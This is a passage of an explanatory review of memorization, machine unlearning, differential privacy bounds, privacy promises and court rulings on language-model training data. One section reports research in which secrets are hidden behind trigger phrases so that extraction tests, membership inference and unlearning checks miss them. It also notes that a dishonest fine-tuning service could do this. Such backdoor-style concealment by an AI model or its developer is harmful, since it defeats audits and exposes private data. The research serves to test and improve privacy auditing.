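Deletion appears to expose an image by removing its close neighbours. For ten images that deletion had exposed, removing only the 25 most influential neighbours of each produced more than half of the increase in exposure. Feldman's simplest model does not predict this, because deleting all the singletons leaves every other subpopulation the same size. But real images resemble one another by degrees, so a very odd image can partly mask a slightly less odd one. In Feldman's model, deletion exposes someone else only when it leaves a subpopulation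 with a single example. For instance, if one of two patients with the same rare drug reaction withdraws, the other patient's record becomes a singleton.

This weakens a common test of unlearning, which counts a record as forgotten if membership inference fails on it. Membership inference might fail on a record now but succeed after other people's data are removed. Deleting one person's data on request may therefore make another person easier to detect, and someone could choose deletions deliberately to cause this. The experiments used image classifiers, so it is unclear how large the effect is in language models, which train on most texts only once.

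### Whether recitation can be separated from ability

If a language model stored memorized text in dedicated parameters, a developer could delete those and leave the rest alone. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, found little sign of such a division. They continued training pairs of identical, partly trained Pythia models, including certain new passages in the data for only one model in each pair. With the same number of exposures to those passages, models from later in training, which were better language models, memorized longer stretches.

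In one pair of small models, only the first had been trained on certain passages. The second still correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the first had apparently memorized. For the remaining tokens, the researchers copied internal states from the first model into the second. This could make the second model produce the next one or two tokens, but almost never four. When a copied state did produce the next token, the second model's own layers could usually perform the same computation from the copied input. Recitation therefore relies heavily on general language processing, and no single state holds a whole passage.

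The same paper tested three unlearning methods on a model with 125 million parameters. Two left 22% of the target passages fully recoverable under the original test and 56% under a stricter one. The third, which switches off selected neurons, resisted recovery better but often made the model produce repetitive text. Other researchers have also often recovered supposedly removed content.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, had more success by targeting recitation in general instead of particular passages. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move in some direction. For a single memorized text, the loss curves sharply in a few directions, because a small change in those directions is enough to disrupt the recitation. These directions differ from text to text, so they look flat when the loss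 is averaged over many texts, while directions that many texts rely on stay curved.

The researchers split weight matrices into components, each linking an input direction to an output direction. They estimated a component's average curvature as λ × μ, where μ measures how strongly ordinary text activates the input direction and λ measures how strongly the loss responds to the output direction. In three layers of OLMo 2 7B, they kept the components with the highest estimated curvature, which together accounted for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

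The original model recited 99.9% of the memorized test passages, and the edited one recited 3.4%. For famous quotations, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. An unlearning method trained on examples of memorized text did nearly as well on similar passages (6.0%) but much worse on the quotations (60.0%). The curvature edit also raised perplexity on other text from 19.0 to 22.8, and its effect on other abilities was uneven:

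| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% relative to the original model for naming a company's chief executive, but hardly changed for common facts, such as a country's largest city. This would be expected if the model stores rare facts much as it stores memorized passages. The damage to arithmetic is harder to explain. In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized sums or may use specialized components for precise calculation.

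Removing memorization can also help when the model has memorized something wrong. After a similar edit, an image network trained with 10% random labels reproduced only 3.5% of those labels, down from 81.6%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. This agrees with Feldman's point that fitting a wrong label does harm when other examples reveal the right one.

A cruder edit that ignored curvature worked almost as well on OLMo 2 7B, which then recited 3.0% of passages and 17.5% of quotations. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that recitation can be partly separated from reasoning than that curvature is the best way to separate them. Neither edit can remove one person's record while keeping everyone else's. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed any memories, since suppressed text tends to resurface.

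### Benchmarks for language models

Two widely used benchmarks test whether a method can remove chosen texts from a model. TOFU uses invented biographies, and MUSE uses news articles and *Harry Potter* fan fiction. In both, the model learns the material during fine-tuning, so success on these benchmarks does not show that a method can remove something learned in pretraining.

The Hubble models make it possible to test removal on pretraining data, because their developers inserted texts into that data a known number of times. Wei and colleagues worked with the largest model and tried to remove half of the book passages and invented biographies that had been inserted 256 times. They used the other half to check whether the removal affected only its targets. An ideal method would make the model perform on the first half like one trained without those texts, and leave its performance on everything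 else unchanged.

None of the three methods tested worked well enough. All of them weakened the model's memory of the target texts, but they also damaged its memory of the texts it should have kept and its performance on similar unseen texts. Training the model on the texts to be kept while it unlearned the others did not solve the problem, and two of the three methods did worse that way.

This collateral damage comes from the methods, and the long-tail theorem does not explain it. Removing one invented biography should have little effect on what a model knows about another invented person, so a retrained model would have kept the second half almost intact. However, the benchmark may overstate how hard it is to remove a text that occurs once, because a text repeated 256 times is far more firmly memorized than a typical private record.

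Memorization sinks and external fact stores came closer to matching retraining in the tests described earlier, but a developer cannot add either to an ordinary model after training.

### Guarantees of removal

Tests can show that unlearning failed but cannot prove that it succeeded. Certified methods change the parameters of an existing model and come with a proof that, under stated assumptions, the result satisfies the (ε, δ) definition.

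The strength of the guarantee depends on epsilon and on how a retrained model would behave. A retrained network labels the upturned frog correctly 13% of the time. If delta is negligible, the guarantee allows an unlearned network to do so up to 35% of the time at epsilon 1 and up to 88% at epsilon 2, which is close to the 98% for a network trained with the photograph. The guarantee is much stronger for an arbitrary secret. If the choir treasurer's ten-digit number occurs only in the forget set, a retrained model would guess it about once in ten billion attempts. At epsilon 2, the unlearned model would still guess it with a probability below one in a billion, plus delta.

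A model trained with differential privacy already meets this definition for any single record at the same epsilon and delta, even if the developer does nothing when a deletion request arrives. But it loses accuracy on rare cases even if no one ever requests deletion. Certified unlearning lets a model memorize singletons and keep the benefit until someone requests their deletion. This is its main attraction given the long-tail theorem, but it doesn't protect a record before the request.

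So far, these guarantees are of little use for large language models. Bogen and colleagues note that nearly all such methods were designed for models that choose from a fixed set of labels, and that a guarantee can fail when a real system violates the proof's assumptions. Many of the proofs assume a bowl-shaped loss, which deep networks do not have. Exact methods that limit retraining need a special training procedure from the start, and they require a great deal of computation at the scale of current models.

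Even exact removal covers only the records the developer puts in the forget set, and choosing them can be difficult. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's photographs should cover family pictures, or pictures with that person in the background. Retraining without the choir's page will not remove the treasurer's number if it also appears on a page the developer overlooked.

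A model may also reconstruct something it was not trained on. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on openly licensed pictures, but it can draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse because some of those pictures were personal photographs that showed the character. Similarly, a model trained without one person's medical record might infer that person's condition from the records of similar patients and a few details in the prompt. Bogen and colleagues argue that a model could also produce a phone number that was not in its training data. This example is weaker, because the model would have almost no chance of producing ten random digits in the right order.

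Suppression can cover some of what removal misses, but it creates its own privacy problem. A filter needs some record of the treasurer's number to block it reliably, so the operator has to keep the information that the treasurer wanted deleted.

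## What can be promised about the confidentiality of training data

Developers commonly make five promises about a person's data: that they never trained on it, that they filter what the model writes, that their tests found no leak, that they trained with differential privacy, or that they deleted the data on request. Each promise covers something different, so a developer can keep one while the information leaks another way.

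### Exclusion, filtering and deletion

"We never trained on your data" is the strongest of the five promises, because a record left out of training can't affect the parameters. But the promise usually covers a source, such as a customer's account, while the customer cares about the facts in it. A hospital may keep its records out of a model that still learns of a patient's illness from a relative's post on a public forum. The promise is false if the developer builds on a model that another company trained on the record, and doubtful if the developer trains on text generated by such a model. It also doesn't cover data that a product reads while answering. Stout (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a brief for the International Center for Law and Economics, points out that personal details in an answer can come from the user's prompt, an uploaded document or a web search.

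A filter supports a promise only about what one product shows its users. Lemley and Cooper note that a filtered product may withhold text that its model has memorized. The promise fails if the information gets past the filter in another form, such as a phone number spelled out in words. It also fails once anyone can run the model without the filter, so a developer who publishes the model's parameters can't make this promise.

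"We deleted your data" can mean that the developer deleted the stored file, will leave the data out of future models, or removed it from the current model. Deleting the file doesn't change a model that has already trained on it, and leaving the data out of future training protects it only in the models trained from then on. Removing it from the current model requires retraining without it or using a method that guarantees removal, since most unlearning methods only suppress the data in the model's outputs. Any version of the promise is false if the developer overlooks a copy of the data. Once other people have downloaded the model, the developer can't remove anything from their copies.

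### A six-digit code under differential privacy

Suppose a six-digit door code occurs in one training record, and every code is equally likely to someone who hasn't seen that record. A model trained without the record would produce the code with probability one in a million. Under differential privacy with epsilon 2, training on the record can multiply this probability by at most e², or about 7.4. The model therefore produces the code with probability at most 7.4 in a million, plus delta. If delta is 10⁻⁵, the limit is 17.4 in a million, and more than half of that comes from delta.

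A real attacker may make more than one guess. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, published in August, consider an attacker who can send any number of prompts, adapt them to the replies, read the model's probabilities and then submit a list of m guesses. They prove that

chance that the list contains the secret ≤ e^ε × κ + δ

Here κ (kappa) is the chance that an attacker who knows everything else in the training data, but can't use the model, would succeed with the best list of m guesses. With 1,000 guesses at the door code, κ is 0.1%, and at epsilon 2 the chance of success with the model is at most 0.74%. If the attacker can narrow the code down to ten candidates, a single guess has a 10% chance of success without the model and at most a 74% chance with it.

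Che and colleagues also show that when delta is zero, some private algorithms reach the exact limit, so no proof could lower it for all of them. This gives a rule for which secrets a guarantee protects. Let H be the secret's min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of its most likely value. The attacker's chance stays below an acceptable risk τ (tau, at most one half) if

H ≥ ε × log₂ e + log₂(m/τ)

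With an epsilon of 2, a secret needs about 9.5 bits of entropy to keep the risk that an attacker guesses it in one try to 1%. The door code has 19.9 bits and a random four-digit PIN has 13.3, so both have enough. A birthday without the year has only 8.5, which is too few.

Repetition weakens the limit quickly, because group privacy multiplies epsilon by the number of records that contain the secret. If the code occurs in three records, the limit is 0.04%, and if it occurs in five, the limit is 2.2%. If it occurs in ten, the exponent is 20 and the formula gives 485, which doesn't limit a probability because it is greater than 1. Even the sharpest version of the bound, with delta at zero, allows a probability of 99.97%.

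A promise of differential privacy is false if the training code doesn't do what the proof assumes, for instance because it clips the average gradient of a batch instead of each example's gradient. It is misleading if the developer leaves out epsilon, delta, the privacy unit or the dataset it covers. Vendors lacked a common standard for such claims, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance for judging them, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, final version March 2025). When NIST announced the draft, it pictured the factors to check as a pyramid, with epsilon at the top and exposure during data collection at the base. A small epsilon doesn't protect people whose raw records are stolen before training.

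The privacy unit is the easiest part of a claim to misread. NIST's glossary defines event-level privacy as protection for one event, such as a single transaction or row. If ten rows of a customer's history contain the door code, event-level privacy at epsilon 2 gives the customer only the ten-record limit, which is worthless. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the guideline, says that small groups tend to stand out and may need more noise. By the long-tail argument, noise also reduces accuracy most for these groups.

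### What tests can miss

A developer's statement that its tests found no leak covers only the attacks, model and records it tested. A better attack can extract data that those tests missed, and a new training run can produce a model that leaks. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that extraction rises sharply once a sensitive record appears often enough in the fine-tuning data, but that this threshold varies substantially between models and between training runs. A clean result for one model is therefore weak evidence that a retrained version won't leak.

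Tests can also measure the wrong thing. Che and colleagues compared extraction with counterfactual memorization, which researchers estimate from the probabilities a model gives to a text's tokens. With epsilon at 2 and delta at zero, differential privacy keeps the chance of extracting the door code below 7.4 in a million but allows a counterfactual memorization score of up to 0.76. They constructed an extreme case in each direction to prove that neither measure limits the other.

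In one construction, a model memorizes a secret that nobody can extract. At each step, the model narrows the next token to a few equally likely candidates, only one of which is right. Che and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model this way, with 256 equally likely versions of each secret. A test based on the model's loss distinguished the true secrets from unseen text perfectly, but a list of 16 guesses contained the secret in only one of 16 trials, the rate expected by chance.

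The other construction hides a secret behind a trigger, a phrase that makes the model output the secret. The researchers fine-tuned two models with about 1.5 billion parameters on such phrases. The trigger recovered the secret at least 98% of the time. Standard extraction tests instead prompt the model with the start of the secret's own document, which essentially never recovered it. Common membership inference attacks detected only 8 to 23% of secrets one or two tokens long, at a false alarm rate of 5%, but 94 to 98% of secrets with 16 tokens. LiRA, a stronger attack that trains comparison models, detected them all. To evade LiRA as well, the researchers left the original model unchanged and placed a lookup in front of it that returned the secret whenever the trigger appeared.

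These results matter most when the developer is suspected of hiding secrets in the model. Hiding a secret this way requires control over training or over how the model runs, which a dishonest fine-tuning service would have. Someone who can only add documents to the training data can't do it. The experiments therefore don't show how often ordinary training leaves secrets that standard tests miss, though it does happen. Che and colleagues cite the unusual prompts that made ChatGPT emit training text in 2023 as a natural example.

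A test of deletion can fail for the same reason. The researchers planted one secret in plain text and another behind a trigger, then ran unlearning methods until a standard check indicated that the model had forgotten both. With the better method, the extraction rate for the plain secret fell from 92% to 2% on one model and from 83% to 12% on the other. The trigger still produced its secret every time in three of the four combinations of model and method, and 81% of the time in the fourth. The documents containing the trigger were still in the data the methods were meant to preserve.

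Tests can raise false alarms too. When Che and colleagues tested a model trained privately at epsilon 4, guessing without the model reproduced 32% of the planted secrets with less than about 9.1 bits of min-entropy, but none of the 39 above that level. Extracting an easily guessed secret therefore doesn't show that a privacy guarantee has failed. Testers should plant long random strings instead.

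Tests of private fine-tuning extracted nothing and measured almost no counterfactual memorization, with epsilon anywhere from 0.05 to 16 and up to eight copies of a planted text. In non-private fine-tuning, the memorization score rose from 0.007 with one copy to 0.552 with eight. The formal limit is useless at epsilon 16 with eight copies, so a developer can report the protection observed there for a particular model but can't guarantee it.

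### Secrets without clear boundaries

To delete a record or protect it with differential privacy, someone must be able to say where a secret begins and ends. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that this is rarely possible in ordinary language. (This is Hannah Brown, not the Brown of the hypercube results.) Their standard is that a model should reveal information only in the contexts for which people shared it. For example, a crisis counsellor may tell an ambulance crew something a patient said, but may not tell a newspaper.

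Some secrets are known to many people. Over 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, for more than a year before they published anything. If a developer had trained a model on their e-mails with user-level privacy at epsilon 2, the exponent in the privacy guarantee for a fact that all of them mentioned would have been at least 600. Deduplication would not have helped, because the messages discussed the same subject in different words. Brown, Lee and colleagues conclude that there is no number of people above which a shared secret stops being sensitive. This is a serious objection to using differential privacy alone, since it protects a secret less as more people discuss it. Excluding the whole correspondence would have worked, but the developer would have needed to know that it was confidential.

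Text can also expose a person who wrote none of it. In the published e-mails of the energy company Enron, an employee sent his wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange insurance. Differential privacy can still protect her. If the nine-digit number occurs only in messages by her husband and his colleague, user-level privacy at epsilon 2 keeps the chance that a model produces it below one in 10 million, plus delta. Promises that depend on her own actions, such as opting out of training or requesting deletion of what she wrote, don't protect her because she has no account and wrote none of the messages.

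The outcome is different for a fact that is easy to guess. In another of their examples, Alice tells Bob that she is getting divorced, and Bob tells Charlie. Deleting Alice's messages leaves Bob's, one of which only asks who will have custody of the children. Even if only one record mentioned the divorce, a yes-or-no fact has little min-entropy. Using a model trained at epsilon 2, someone who would otherwise guess right half the time could be right up to 93% of the time.

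A promise to train only on public data may not protect a leaked home address. If someone posts the address to encourage harassment and dozens of sites copy it, the address becomes public, though the person who lives there never meant it to be. Per-record privacy gives almost no protection because the address appears in so many records, and a deletion request works only if the developer finds every page. Even if the sites later remove the address, a model trained on the old pages may preserve it. Brown, Lee and colleagues warn that a model can become an archive of deleted text in this way. An output filter is more useful here than in the other cases because the operator can look for the specific address.

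Finally, a model can infer a person's illness from the records of similar patients, even if that person's own record was never in the training data. None of the five promises covers this, unless the filter blocks such answers altogether. Differential privacy allows this by design, because leaving the person's record out of training would hardly change the answer. The person still loses some privacy, but the training data remain confidential.

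Brown, Lee and colleagues recommend training shared models only on text that people intended for the public, and fine-tuning on a person's private text only for that person. This would prevent many of these problems, but it would rule out a shared model that learns from hospital records. They also admit that it is hard to tell which text people meant to be public. The leaked address, for example, would appear on pages that look like any others.

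### What the theorems rule out

The inequality that limits an attacker's chance of extracting the door code also sets Feldman's ceiling on accuracy for singletons, examples that are the only ones of their kind in the training data. A model can't apply this limit only to people with bad intentions. The limit protects the door code's owner, but it also makes the model fail the next patient with a rare drug reaction if the right treatment is recorded in only one earlier patient's file.

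The theorems therefore don't forbid private models. They forbid a combination: near-optimal accuracy on rare cases together with strong protection of those same cases, when the model learns about them from the same data. They also require that the rest of the data doesn't reveal the answers and that such cases make up a substantial share of what the model will meet. A developer who gives up one part of the combination can promise the others:

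- **Lower accuracy on rare cases.** VaultGemma's developers could guarantee strong protection for each sequence because they accepted a much less capable model.
- **Other data.** A developer can collect more examples of each kind of case, or learn the same patterns from data that need no protection.
- **Weaker protection.** At epsilon 8, the theorem hardly limits accuracy on a singleton with ten possible labels, but the guarantee still protects a random ten-digit phone number.

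In theory, a model could learn a rare patient's diagnosis and still keep the patient's phone number secret, because a diagnosis is much easier to guess. Current methods fall short of this because the noise in DP-SGD reduces accuracy much more than the theorem requires.

Restricting access is another option, because the theorems concern what a model reveals to people who can use it. A hospital could train an ordinary model on its records and let only the doctors treating those patients use it. The hospital's promise of confidentiality would then depend on its staff and security, and would fail if someone stole the model.

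### When European regulators consider a model anonymous

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed these questions in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. If a model is anonymous, the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, does not apply to running it, as long as this involves no other personal data. This holds even if the developer used personal data unlawfully in training.

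The EDPB rejects the view that a trained model is always anonymous because it consists of numbers. Regulators have to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, whether deliberately or by accident. The assessment covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A public model therefore needs more testing than one that only a company's employees can access.

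Both likelihoods must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a developer can't meet the test by showing that a model reproduces only 1% of its training passages on average. The few people with unusual or often-copied records may account for most of that 1%. The opinion lists the uniqueness of training records as a relevant factor, which fits the theory of the long tail. It gives no number for "insignificant", so it is unclear whether a likelihood of, say, 7.4 in a million would qualify.

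The EDPB's conclusions about the separate promises are close to those of the technical research. Output controls may make it harder to obtain personal data through queries without reducing the risk of direct extraction. Passing tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. Differential privacy counts in a developer's favour, but no measure is conclusive. The developer also has to document its measures and tests, and a regulator that can't confirm that effective measures were taken may find that the developer has breached its duty of accountability.

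### Whether a model contains its training data

Courts have considered memorization in copyright cases. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, a case summary, reports that the court found that the models behind ChatGPT contained the lyrics at issue in reproducible form and held that such memorization is itself a reproduction under copyright law. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics of nine songs, both in the model and in its outputs, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

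The order could be difficult to carry out. According to *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, the court accepted that developers can't easily remove data from a trained model but still made them responsible for preventing further infringement. The law firm MME (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and the case summary lists the appeal as pending.

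The English High Court reached the opposite conclusion about an image generator in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, also in 2025, holding that the model Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. US courts have not yet decided the question, according to Lemley and Cooper. They expect the law to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. If a model does contain a copy, making the model infringes copyright, and so does each download of it, even if nobody ever prompts it for the work, unless a defence such as fair use applies. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these lawsuits, but had no clients in the area as of July 2026. He and Cooper call the result they predict unsatisfying as policy.

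*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) objects that extracting a work doesn't prove that the model holds a copy, because the user chooses the prompt and may supply much of the information. The objection is fair for tests that give a model 50 tokens of the original. It is weaker against Lemley and Cooper's finding that Llama 3.1 70B continues the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" with the text of *Harry Potter*.

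Stout makes a similar argument about privacy. He writes that a language model has no table of stored records, so the law should focus on what a model discloses. He cites tests in which recent models reproduced about 1 to 4% of passages, and an early study in which researchers confirmed 604 extracted texts among more than 600,000 outputs, or about 0.1%. The 0.1% figure underestimates how often the model reproduced its training data, because the researchers checked only 1,800 of the outputs. Stout also says that models are unlikely to reproduce a private person's details unless many pages repeat them. This claim is better supported, and it agrees with the evidence on singletons. But it describes current models, and people whose details are widely copied can face a higher risk than the low average rates suggest.

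The two sides agree on most of the technical facts, including that nobody can locate a particular document inside a model and that models nevertheless reproduce some documents almost word for word. They disagree about which legal duties follow. "Our model does not store your data" is therefore a poor promise, because its truth depends on what a court takes "store" to mean. A developer can be more precise by stating how likely a particular kind of record is to be recovered, by whom, and with what access to the model.
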